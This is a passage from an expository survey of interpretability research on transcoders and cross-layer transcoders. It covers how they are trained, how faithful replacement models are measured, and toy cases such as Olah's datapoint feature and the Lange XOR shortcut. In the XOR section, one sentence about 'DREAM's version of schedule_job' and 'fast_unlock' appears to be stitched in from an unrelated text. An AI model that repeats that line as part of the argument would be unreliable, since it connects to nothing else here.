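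To train a transcoder, researchers leave the network unchanged, run it on as many as billions of tokens, and record *x* and *y*. They then adjust the transcoder's weights to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. A common version is

loss = ‖*y* − *ŷ*‖² + *λ* (*a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub> + … + *a*<sub>*n*</sub>)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real output and the prediction. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation. Researchers choose *λ*, and a higher value leaves fewer features active but makes the predictions worse. A top-*k* transcoder needs no penalty because at most *k* of its features can be active.

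Neither term measures whether a person can understand a feature, or whether the transcoder computes *y* from *x* in the same way as the MLP. Researchers label the features afterwards by looking at the text on which each one is most active and the tokens it makes more likely.

### Features that write to several layers

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer, but has separate output weights for that layer and for every later one. The prediction for layer *ℓ* therefore adds up contributions from all layers so far:

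*ŷ*<sup>*ℓ*</sup> = *W*<sup>1→*ℓ*</sup> *a*<sup>1</sup> + *W*<sup>2→*ℓ*</sup> *a*<sup>2</sup> + … + *W*<sup>*ℓ*→*ℓ*</sup> *a*<sup>*ℓ*</sup>

The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all layers. For each feature *i*, the penalty is *λ* tanh(*c* ‖*w*<sub>*i*</sub>‖ *a*<sub>*i*</sub>), where *w*<sub>*i*</sub> contains all the feature's output weights and *c* is another number that researchers choose. Because tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the total comes close to counting active features. Including the output weights prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking a feature's activation and enlarging its weights to compensate.

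Ameisen and colleagues trained such transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and the largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active per token.

The main benefit is shorter explanations. Successive layers of a network often strengthen the same information. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the 18-layer model has to answer "Denmark". With an ordinary transcoder for each layer, the explanation contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this gives the transcoder a different causal structure from the network, which increases the risk that the two use different mechanisms.

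### The full and the local replacement model

The full replacement model replaces every MLP's output with the transcoders' predictions and runs attention as before. An error in an early layer gives later features inputs unlike those in training, so the errors can compound.

How much this affects a score depends on the test. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes three tests. The first replaces one MLP at a time. The second replaces all of them but gives each transcoder the input the original network would have had at that point. The third also replaces all of them, but each transcoder reads the replacement's own residual stream, errors included. A replacement that reproduced each MLP's computation exactly would score about the same on all three, so a large gap between the scores suggests that the replacement's computation differs from the original's.

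For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues also build a local replacement model. They run the original network on the prompt, record the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's prediction at every layer and position, and add this difference back as a fixed error term. They also freeze that run's attention patterns, which determine how much each position reads from the others, and the divisors it used to rescale the residual stream. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows.

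On its own prompt, the local model matches every activation and output of the original exactly, because each layer's output is *ŷ* + (*y* − *ŷ*), which equals *y* whatever *ŷ* is. A transcoder with random weights would match just as well, because the error terms would make up the whole difference. The exact match is therefore no evidence about mechanism, and Ameisen and colleagues say it doesn't guarantee that the two models share one. They compare it to approximating a curve near one point, where the approximation is exact at that point and less accurate further away.

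Measuring how much of the explanation depends on the error terms is more informative. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with a replacement score, the share of influence on the answer that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error terms. In one example, the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders.

### Measuring the output match

Researchers use three main measures of how closely a replacement matches the original. Top-1 agreement is the share of cases in which both models rank the same token as most likely. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities the two models give to every token. It is the sum of *p*(*t*) log(*p*(*t*)/*q*(*t*)) over all tokens *t*, where *p* is the original's probability and *q* is the replacement's, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The fraction of variance unexplained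 applies to the MLPs' outputs, not the final answer, and is the reconstruction error divided by the error of always predicting the average output.

Top-token agreement and KL divergence can give conflicting results. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If the original gives them 60% and 40% and the replacement gives them 90% and 10%, the models agree on the top token, but the KL divergence is 0.31. If the original gives them 51% and 49% and the replacement gives them 49% and 51%, the models disagree on the top token, but the KL divergence is below 0.001.

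Published scores also come from different models and tasks. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen-3, a family of open language models, on prompts that ask the model to store, update or look up facts about a user. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaces the MLPs of the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell], and *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) examines the image classifier ViT-B/32.

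| Source | Original network | Test set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer language model | tokens from public text that the original predicts correctly, with under 80% confidence | top-1 agreement about 50% |
| Mao and colleagues | Qwen-3 0.6B | 50 prompts for each of three memory tasks | top-1 agreement 98.7%, KL 0.0004 |
| Mao and colleagues | Qwen-3 8B | the same number of prompts for each task | top-1 agreement 97.3%, KL 0.0015 |
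| *DifFRACT* | FLUX.1 [schnell], all 32 MLPs replaced | 512 prompts | similar but not identical images |
| *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* | ViT-B/32 | CIFAR-100 images | typically 5% to 11% of variance unexplained |

The 50% and the 98.7% come from different tests, so they don't show that one replacement is twice as good as the other. Ameisen and colleagues left out the tokens that the original found easy, which a replacement is most likely to get right. Mao and colleagues ended every prompt just before the answer, and in one of their three tasks the answer is one of only four words. They used 150 prompts per model, so 98.7% means 148 matches and 97.3% means 146. They also don't specify whether the replacement included error terms, which would push agreement towards 100% regardless of the transcoders' quality.

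A high score also needs a baseline. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compares a reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with the base model it came from. Even without a transcoder, the two models agreed on the top token 60.8% of the time across 5 million tokens of the reasoning model's text, because many tokens are easy to predict. So 60% agreement on an unfiltered test set could mean very little.

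A close match at each layer doesn't guarantee a close match in the final output. The 18-layer model's normalised reconstruction error was only about 11.5%, yet half the answers on the harder tokens changed. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that layer match and output match can even rank replacements in opposite orders. In Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, they kept only the few dozen most active neurons in each layer, set the rest to zero, and trained a linear correction for each layer's output. This replacement had a lower KL divergence than one built from transcoders, but left much more variance unexplained.

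Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture does not affect the model's behaviour. They give more weight to KL divergence, because a replacement should explain behaviour on its own. However, the comparison favours the neurons, because the loss for the neurons' correction included KL divergence. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* retrained its transcoders on KL divergence too, to rule out this kind of advantage in another comparison.

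### Agreement after every layer

Transcoder training compares the prediction with the network's own numbers at every layer, not just with its final answer. This responds to the objection that two programs with the same output may work quite differently, as with the loop and the formula that both add the numbers from 1 to *n*.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses sorting algorithms to explain why this matters. Many algorithms produce the same sorted list, but the contents of their memory along the way reveal which one ran. Given 2, 3, 1, selection sort first swaps the smallest number to the front, giving 1, 3, 2. Insertion sort first checks that 2 and 3 are in order and leaves the list unchanged. Both have 1, 2, 3 after the next step. Olah suggests that two sorting algorithms forced to have the same memory contents after every computational step would probably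 have to be the same algorithm. The loop and the formula would fail such a test too, because the formula has no running total.

A transcoder is under a similar constraint. It starts from the network's real residual stream and must reproduce the MLP's real output in a single nonlinear step, so it can't carry out a long alternative calculation. Ameisen and colleagues also hope that matching the network at each layer and training on varied text will keep the replacement model's mechanisms close to the network's.

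Mixing original and replaced layers can test whether the replaced layers have learned to correct each other's errors. If they have, restoring some of the originals could make the match worse. *Transcoder Adapters* reports this test for transcoders that stand in for the difference between a base model and a reasoning model. The KL divergence fell steadily as more of the original layers were used, which suggests that each replaced layer does the job of its own layer. That result depended on the training loss. Without one of its terms, the internal activations still matched closely, but the mixed models did much worse.

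The argument limits how far the mechanisms can diverge, but leaves some room within each step. Olah offers it as partial reassurance, then constructs a small case in which a transcoder diverges anyway. The argument is also weaker for cross-layer transcoders. Their prediction for layer 10 can come largely from features that read layer 1, so they can match every layer's output while skipping steps the network takes in between.

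### Changing features in the original network

Researchers can also test an explanation on the original network. Suppose an attribution graph suggests that a feature helps to produce an answer. They choose new activations *a*′, with that feature set to zero or another value, add *W*<sub>dec</sub>(*a*′ − *a*) to the original MLP's output, and run the rest of the network. The answer could fail to change as the graph predicts, so a match is evidence for the explanation.

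*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) retells the best-known example, which comes from Anthropic's companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answers "Austin", and the graph shows a "Texas" feature becoming active along the way. When the researchers suppressed that feature and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

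The results for arithmetic are more mixed. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one path in Claude 3.5 Haiku that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model confidently answered 98, which is about the right size and has the last digit that 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

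Hanna and Ameisen's work on Qwen-3 shows that such tests can also fail to support a hypothesis. They asked whether the models plan a rhyme before reaching the end of a line of verse. At the end of a couplet's first line, they turned down the features for its rhyme and turned up those for another. The larger models then produced the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases. Without intervention, the largest model rhymed correctly in about 60%. If a model also planned the words leading up to the rhyme, the line it wrote after the intervention should have suited the new rhyme better than its original line did. It didn't, and Hanna and Ameisen conclude there is little sign of strong backward planning.

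Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well their graphs predict the effects of interventions in general. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the graph and recorded the effect on every later feature. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two orders matched exactly.

This figure probably overstates the evidence about mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the direct effect of one feature on the next follows from fixed weights once attention is frozen, so the experiment is almost bound to confirm it. If a graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C makes a token more likely, turning down A will lower B more or less automatically, so only the effects on C and the token really test the graph.

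A broader test was less favourable. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compared their responses. One layer later, the responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably in later layers, and the sizes of the responses diverged even more than their directions. Larger transcoders, which match outputs better, did slightly worse on this test.

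The individual case studies are also coarser than the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features together, checked only whether the effects went in the right direction, and reported the choice of layers with the largest effect. To change an answer, they often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values. A change that large might work by a route the network doesn't normally use.

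Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a transcoder with no error on its training text might have learned a different function, which would show only on other inputs. They cannot guarantee that the mechanisms are the same as the original model's, and they think their descriptions may be accurate only at a very coarse level.

### When prediction and control may be enough

Some researchers would accept judging a replacement model by its outputs. Ameisen and colleagues judge a method by how far it produces valid hypotheses about a model's behaviour. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish pragmatic interpretability, which aims at measurable tasks, from research that seeks complete mechanistic understanding. On the pragmatic view, an explanation succeeds if it lets people predict and change what a network does. Enders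 and colleagues similarly judge decompiled code by how useful it is to the reader.

Mao and colleagues used transcoder features to diagnose errors in AI agents that have a memory. When such an agent gives a wrong answer, it may have failed to record a fact, mishandled an update, or misread what it had stored, and its fluent text often doesn't reveal which. Their method identified the failed stage correctly 76.2% of the time, compared with 73.1% for a language model that read a record of the agent's steps and 67.4% for a classifier trained on the network's internal states. The features are useful here whether or not they correspond to units that the network itself uses, although the advantage over reading the record is only about three percentage points.

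The pragmatic view is strongest where people can keep checking the predictions. Mao and colleagues could score their diagnoses because they had cases with known answers. The pragmatic view is weaker when the purpose is to predict what a network will do in situations nobody has tried, since a replacement with a different mechanism may pass every test and still be wrong in those situations. Olah regards explanations that people can trust in such situations as one of the deepest hopes of this research.

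### What a behavioural test can separate

Šekrst and Geld object to the criterion itself. They write mainly about a newer method that describes a network's internal states in English, but their objection also covers transcoders. If researchers call a replacement faithful because its outputs match, they can infer only those facts about the original that affect its outputs. Two mechanisms that give the same output in every test count as equally faithful, even if the readable parts of the replacement correspond to nothing in the network. They compare the replacement to a model organism in biology. Researchers study a mouse because it is manageable, then apply the results to people by assuming a similarity they seldom test.

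This objection refutes anyone who treats top-1 agreement or KL divergence as proof that a replacement model shares the original's mechanism. It is weaker against Ameisen and colleagues, who train on every layer's output, reserve the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for agreement under interventions, and say that matching activations don't establish it. But these stricter tests still compare behaviour, only at more points and under more conditions, so they rule out more possible mechanisms but can't guarantee that only one is left.

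Šekrst and Geld concede that interventions on the original network are partly independent of the replacement. Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, not the transcoder, answered "Sacramento". If the transcoder had misrepresented the computation, it would tend to predict effects that failed to appear. They call such interventions the best available standard, but say that they reduce the problem without removing it, because the features that researchers manipulate still come from the transcoder. An intervention can show that pushing the network in the "Texas" direction changes its answer, but not that "Texas" is one of the units in which the network does its own computing.

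## The case that matching outputs can hide a different mechanism

Researchers seldom know which mechanism a large language model uses, so it is hard for them to notice when a transcoder has learned a different one. They can check this in a network small enough to write out in full. Transcoders for two such networks match the outputs well in training but compute them differently. The sparsity penalty contributes to the difference in both cases, because one feature made for a particular input can replace several general ones.

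### A feature that the network doesn't have

Olah's network turns each number in its input into its absolute value. It has two ReLU units for each coordinate *i*:

*y*<sub>*i*</sub> = ReLU(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) + ReLU(−*x*<sub>*i*</sub>)

For an input of 0.4, the first unit outputs 0.4 and the second outputs zero. For −0.4, the outputs are swapped. No unit takes input from more than one coordinate.

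In the training data, each coordinate is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data recovers the network's own units almost exactly. Olah then repeated one input, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), until it made up 5% of the data, and the transcoder developed an extra feature that adds this to the output:

*p* · ReLU(*λ* (*p*·*x*) − *b*)

Here *p*·*x* is the sum of the first three coordinates of *x*, and training determines *λ* and *b*. The feature, which Olah calls a datapoint feature, detects *p* and outputs *p*. The network has no mechanism specific to *p*, so the transcoder has memorised *p* where the network did not.

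Suppose *λ* is 1 and *b* is 2. At *p* the sum is 3, the ReLU gives 1, and the transcoder's output in the first three coordinates is (1, 1, 1), which matches the network exactly. The network uses three active units for this, and the transcoder uses one. But at (0.9, 1, 1) the sum is 2.9, the ReLU gives 0.9, and the feature outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The change in one input coordinate has altered all three of the transcoder's outputs, while the network gives (0.9, 1, 1).

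The transcoder reduces its activity only if its ordinary features for those three coordinates are inactive at *p*, and Olah found that their weights had shifted to make them inactive there. For example, a feature could compute ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>/2 − *x*<sub>3</sub>/2), which equals *x*<sub>1</sub> when *x*<sub>1</sub> is positive and the other two are zero, and is zero at *p*. But at (0.5, 0.5, 0) it gives 0.25 instead of 0.5, so the shift can cause new errors.

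Olah scored features for memorisation to find out when datapoint features form. The score is how far a feature's output at *p* extends in the direction of *p*, minus the largest of the output's first three coordinates, with negative results set to zero. The simplified feature above scores 1.73 − 1 = 0.73, and a feature that handles only the first coordinate scores zero. Olah calls the measure crude. Across many training runs, the total score depended on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty. Memorising helps only when the data includes repetition and training includes the penalty.

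Text from the internet contains many repeated passages, such as software licences, so datapoint features could arise in language models too. The network has probably memorised some of these passages itself, so a feature for one isn't necessarily a fault. In the toy network, the fault is obvious only because we know the correct mechanism.

Transcoders for language models sometimes split a general rule into special cases. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues report in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* that Anthropic's transcoders represented addition with "lookup table" features, such as one for a 6 and a 9 giving a final digit of 5. Other research suggests language models arrange numbers geometrically, so a simple transformation can add them. Lindsey and colleagues consider the lookup table accurate in a sense, but think it misses important structure in the model. Their alternative replaces an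 MLP with linear transformations, only a few of which are active at a time.

### Comparing how outputs respond to small changes

Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input is nudged. For the first three coordinates at *p*, the network and the simplified datapoint feature have these Jacobians, with a row for each output and a column for each input:

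```
network      datapoint feature
1  0  0          1  1  1
0  1  0          1  1  1
0  0  1          1  1  1
```

Each output depends only on its own input in the network, but on all three inputs in the transcoder. The outputs at *p* are identical, so comparing them there can't reveal this difference.

Olah also gives a more general reason to study a layer's mechanism through its Jacobian rather than its weights, which is that many sets of weights are equivalent. For example, reordering the units, or doubling a unit's input weights and halving its output weights, does not change what a ReLU layer computes. These changes also leave its Jacobian the same. The Jacobian is the sum, over the active units, of the product of each unit's input and output weights, so it also reflects which units were active together.

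Jacobian matching adds a term to the transcoder's loss:

‖*J*<sub>MLP</sub> − *J*<sub>transcoder</sub>‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two tables. In the example, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6. Computing whole Jacobians for a language model would take a lot of computation, because its layers have thousands of inputs and outputs. Olah instead picks a random direction *v*, computes how each layer responds to a small push in that direction, and compares the responses. If *v* is (1, 1, 1), the network responds with (1, 1, 1) and the feature with (3, 3, 3), so the squared difference is 12. If *v* is (1, 1, −1), the responses are (1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, 1), so the squared difference is 4. The average over all eight choices of signs is 6, the same as the full penalty.

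With this term in the loss, the datapoint feature disappeared from Olah's toy transcoder. The features for the three coordinates remained slightly rotated.

A transcoder may satisfy the new term without reproducing the network's mechanism. A unit such as ReLU(100*x* − 99.99) has a value of 0.01 at *x* = 1 but a slope of 100. Units like this can change the Jacobian a lot while adding little to the output or to a penalty on total activation. Researchers who train networks to resist adversarial inputs call a similar problem gradient masking. Olah found that a tanh penalty helps significantly.

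It may not be desirable for a transcoder to match the network's Jacobian perfectly. If the network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help to represent other things, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one strong response for that feature and nine weak ones that are side effects of the sharing. A transcoder that matched all ten would also copy the side effects. Nobody has established how close the match should be, and Olah presents the proposal as preliminary, with low confidence. Lindsey and colleagues, and Shabalin and Piotrowski, have compared Jacobians in language models, but only to score finished transcoders, not to train them.

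### A two-step computation with one step missing

In Olah's example, the transcoder replaces a single layer and makes errors close to a training point. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) built a case where the transcoder makes no errors on its training data but leaves out a step of the computation.

Their network computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*), where XOR means that exactly one of the two values is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The researchers set the weights by hand. The first layer has four units:

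*e* = ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1)

*f* = ReLU(*b* − *a* − 1)

*g* = ReLU(*c* − *d* − 1)

*h* = ReLU(*d* − *c* − 1)

If *a* and *b* differ, either *e* or *f* is 1. If they are equal, both are zero. The other two units do the same for *c* and *d*. The second layer has one unit, which is active only if both XORs are true:

*i* = ReLU(*e* + *f* + *g* + *h* − 1)

When *a* = 1, *b* = −1, *c* = −1 and *d* = 1, the first layer gives *e* = 1 and *h* = 1, with *f* and *g* at zero. The second layer adds these up, subtracts 1, and gives *i* = 1. If *d* were −1 instead, *h* would be zero and so would *i*.

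Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available in each layer. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly. It used eight of its first-layer features, and with enough sparsity pressure, none of its second-layer features ever activated.

On the input just traced, a single first-layer feature is active. One set of its output weights produces *e* and *h*, and another produces *i*. The transcoder has four such features, one for each combination of inputs that makes the whole formula true. The other four detect when one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding values. Together, the eight features form a lookup table from inputs to answers.

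An attribution graph built from this transcoder would have arrows from the inputs to *e*, *h* and *i*. It would have no arrow from *e* and *h* to *i*, although the network computes *i* only from those two. Setting *e* to zero in the network gives *i* = ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0. In the replacement model, *i* stays at 1 because no active feature takes *e* as an input. DREAM's version of `schedule_job` differs from the binary in a similar way when it tests the inputs again before `fast_unlock`.

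A per-layer transcoder did better. It also reproduced everything perfectly, and its second-layer features read only *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*, even though the original inputs are still in the residual stream.

One feature that writes to several layers can fairly summarise a chain like the Copenhagen features that Ameisen and colleagues found. But Lange and colleagues would treat a layer's result as a separate step if a later layer reads it and turns it into something new. One sign of this is that the two results point in different directions in the residual stream. A stronger test is to cut the connection between the layers in the original network. The behaviour should survive if the layers only reinforce each other and fail, as it does in the XOR network, if one depends on the other's result.

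### Why the loss favours the shortcut

The usual penalty for cross-layer transcoders treats all of a feature's output weights as one vector. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) write it this way in *CLT-Forge*, a software library for training these transcoders, following Ameisen and colleagues. Suppose a feature writes to *N* layers, with output weights of length 1 for each. By Pythagoras's theorem, the combined vector has length √*N*. Separate features for the same *N* layers would have a total length of *N*. For nine layers, the penalty is 3 for the single feature and 9 for the separate ones.

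The tanh further lowers the penalty on one feature that writes to several layers, relative to separate features. If every activation and the constant *c* are 1, the penalty is tanh(3), or about 1.0, for one feature that writes to nine layers, and nine times tanh(1), or about 6.9, for nine separate features. In a top-*k* transcoder, extra output weights add no penalty.

A lookup table usually needs more features than a step-by-step computation, but this doesn't protect against the shortcut, because the penalty depends only on the features that are active on a given input. On the input traced above, the table uses one active feature where the network uses three units, and adding more entries to the table wouldn't change that. The difference in total size can be large. An AND of ten XORs is true for 1,024 combinations of inputs, so a table would need that many features, while a two-step network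 like the one above would need 21 units.

The number of available features is therefore the main limit on this shortcut. The toy transcoder had 32 features per layer for only 16 inputs, enough to memorise them all. A transcoder for a language model has at most millions of features and far more possible texts to cover. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that lookup tables may be infeasible at that scale. Their example proves that a perfect reconstruction can omit a step, but gives little evidence of how often this happens in practice.

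### Evidence from language models

If the incentive works the same way in language models, cross-layer transcoders should have more active features in early layers, since those features can write to the most layers. Lange and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. They trained a cross-layer and a per-layer transcoder in matching ways on 100 million tokens, with about 10,000 features per layer. In the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later ones. In the per-layer transcoder, the numbers were similar across layers, so the first layer's higher count in the cross-layer transcoder is unlikely to come from GPT-2's own activations.

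They also compared attribution graphs for the language model Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts. They added up how much of the positive influence on the most likely next token came from features in each layer. With per-layer transcoders, the total rose roughly evenly with depth. With the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the influence came from the first two layers. This comparison is weaker than the one on GPT-2, because different teams trained the two kinds of transcoder and the training differed in other ways too.

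In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a partial check on a larger model, the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. Their cross-layer transcoder has exactly 360 active features per token, which it can distribute freely among the layers. They compared it with a version that had to use ten in every layer, and treated that version's errors as a measure of how hard each layer is to reproduce.

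| Part of the network | Error with ten features per layer | Active features when free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| first few layers | about 5% to 12% | up to 13.8 (third layer) |
| middle layers | over 40% in layers 15 to 19 | 12 to 14 in most of layers 10 to 22, with a peak of 14.4 in layer 16 |
| last layers | around 25%, but under 4% in the final one | falls to 0.9 in the final layer |

The early layers have more features than the difficulty of reproducing them would suggest, and the last layers have fewer. Zhuo and colleagues give the same explanation as Lange and colleagues, that early features can write to later layers with little extra penalty. But the number of features peaks in the middle of the network, where the layers are hardest to reproduce, so the strong concentration in GPT-2's first layer doesn't seem to be universal. Zhuo and colleagues compared only cross-layer transcoders,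 so their results don't show what an ordinary transcoder with the same freedom would do.

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked at individual features in two open cross-layer transcoders, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature relied on writing to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron in the network, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections don't reflect the network's computation. But a feature that correctly summarised the work of several layers might not resemble any one neuron either, so the correlation can't distinguish good summaries from shortcuts.

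These patterns are consistent with missing steps, but none shows a specific step that a language model takes and its transcoder omits. Lange and colleagues looked for such a step in how the model processes a single sentence.

### Two accounts of the same licence

The MIT licence, a standard software licence, lets people "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" copies of a program. Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after "and/or" with near certainty. The model could have memorised the whole sentence, or it could be combining memorised information about this licence with general patterns of English grammar.

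The attribution graph from per-layer transcoders supports the second account. One group of late features promotes any form of "sell", including "sold" and "selling". Another group responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. Together they favour "sell". On this account, the general circuits are always active, and memory only adds a correction.

The graph from the cross-layer transcoder also has a feature that promotes forms of "sell" and one that is active at the commas in this particular list. These connect mainly to features in the first two layers, which respond to individual tokens or are active on almost any text. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the features for present-tense verbs. On this reading, the model recalls the sentence without using general grammar.

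Lange and colleagues then tested the present-tense features on other text. They had a language model write 20 prompts that contained lists of present-tense verbs and 20 that didn't. The features were active in the expected places in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of the others. When the researchers steered the original network against these features, it predicted "selling" instead of "sell". In a made-up licence, the same steering made words such as "publishing" and "printing" more likely.

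These results somewhat favour the per-layer account. The features aren't specific to the MIT licence, so the cross-layer transcoder can't simply have absorbed them into a memory of it. The intervention also changed the verb's form in the real network, as the per-layer graph would predict. But the intervention doesn't show that Gemma computes the tense in the intermediate step shown in the graph. The features also didn't activate on 9 of the 20 prompts where they should have.

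Lange and colleagues admit that either account could be right. Gemma may use a shallow lookup for this sentence, in which case the cross-layer transcoder is faithful and the per-layer one adds a step that Gemma doesn't perform. Because they don't know Gemma's mechanism, they can't tell from the disagreement which transcoder is wrong, but it does show that at least one of these two standard tools misrepresents how Gemma makes this prediction.

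### Whether a missing step matters if the predictions are right

In the online discussion of the XOR experiment, one reader asked for inputs on which the network and the transcoder give different answers. The reader expected these to be easy to find by using numbers other than 1 and −1. They cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

Lange agreed that a faithful replacement should behave like the original on new data, and thought the test worth trying on language models too, but holds that faithfulness requires more. For example, two models might both multiply any pair of numbers perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in schools. Their outputs would always match, but their internal circuits would differ. Another reader thought that a transcoder with features in only one layer could still be faithful. Lange replied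 that this is impossible when the real circuit has two steps. A transcoder is meant to show how the model solved the task, and perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee that it does.

Olah's example meets the first reader's standard, because the datapoint feature gives a wrong answer at (0.9, 1, 1). The XOR network is a harder case than the reader expected. A lookup table for *i* needs only four units, one for each combination that makes the formula true. The unit for the input traced earlier is

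ReLU(*a* − *b* − *c* + *d* − 3)

and the other three differ only in their signs. The sum of the four units equals the network's *i* for every input whose values all lie between −1 and 1, and not only for the 16 in the training data. With *a* = 0.9, *b* = −0.9, *c* = −1 and *d* = 0.8, for example, both give 0.6. They can disagree only when a value leaves that range. With *a* = 1.5, *b* = −1, *c* = 1 and *d* = 1, the network gives 0.5 and the table gives zero. The trained transcoder has different weights from this simple table and might fail sooner, but the table shows that a missing step needn't cause errors on every new kind of input.

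*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* compares clean and error-carrying inputs, but this comparison would also miss the omitted step, because the XOR transcoder makes no errors on its 16 inputs.

Changing the network's internal state reveals the missing step, since setting *e* to zero changes *i* in the network but not in the replacement. If "new situations" include such interventions, a transcoder that omits a step also fails by the first reader's standard, because it makes wrong predictions. If only the network's answers to ordinary inputs matter, the lookup table may be good enough. It isn't good enough for some uses Lange and colleagues have in mind, such as checking whether a model carries out the intermediate calculations in a maths problem, or whether its written reasoning matches its internal computation. A transcoder that turns several steps into a lookup would lead to the wrong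 answer in both cases.

### Attempts to remove the incentive

Lange and colleagues suggest several changes to cross-layer transcoders but hadn't systematically tested any of them. One is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would prevent the longest shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training. In a network with 80 layers, a full cross-layer transcoder needs 3,240 sets of output weights. A limit of five layers per feature would reduce this to about 400, though shortcuts within five layers would still be possible. Another suggestion is to reward features whose activity follows that of real neurons.

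They also consider penalizing uneven numbers of active features across layers, but warn that this could make a transcoder learn spurious features for layers that do very little. In Zhuo and colleagues' comparison, the version with ten features in every layer left 27.6% of the variance unexplained and had a replacement score of 0.58, against 27.1% and 0.62 for the version in which the number could vary by layer. Forcing an even distribution therefore makes fairly little difference on these measures, but neither can detect a skipped step, so the comparison doesn't show whether the forced features are real.

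Lange and colleagues think the most promising change is to measure the length of the output weights for each layer separately and add up the results. A feature that writes to nine layers would then have a total length of 9 instead of 3, the same as nine separate features. Anthropic's researchers had already used such a sum in 2024 for the crosscoder, a related method described in the Transformer Circuits Thread.

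Jakob Hansen tried this while training cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 models and saw little change in how active features were spread across the layers. The experiment was brief and informal, and it did not measure faithfulness. The tanh may partly explain the result. The crosscoder's penalty had no tanh, so doubling the total length doubled the penalty. With a tanh, and with the same numbers as before, one feature that writes to nine layers has a penalty of tanh(9), still about 1.0, while nine separate features still have a total penalty of about 6.9. Adding up the lengths removes the single feature's advantage inside the tanh, but the tanh itself restores most of it. Hansen also found that the change produced a wider range of output weights, which made the constant inside the tanh harder to set, and suggested adding another term to penalise those weights directly.

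## Whether a closer output match brings the mechanism closer

The toy networks show that a transcoder can match a network's outputs while computing them differently, but not whether improving the match usually brings the mechanism closer. Several studies from 2026 measured both output match and similarity of mechanism on the same replacement models. Training a transcoder to predict a layer's output from that layer's input seems to bring the transcoder's units closer to the network's, but training it to match the network's final output can move them further away.

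### Networks whose units are known

For most language models, researchers have no list of correct features to compare a transcoder's features with. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small five-layer model on short children's stories that does provide such a list. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active contribute to its output at any position. The output is therefore always a sum of eight known lists of weights, which is the form that a top-*k* transcoder assumes. The neurons are also easier to interpret than those of an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. Another language model described 100 of them and used the descriptions to predict which texts would activate each one. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for the ordinary model's neurons.

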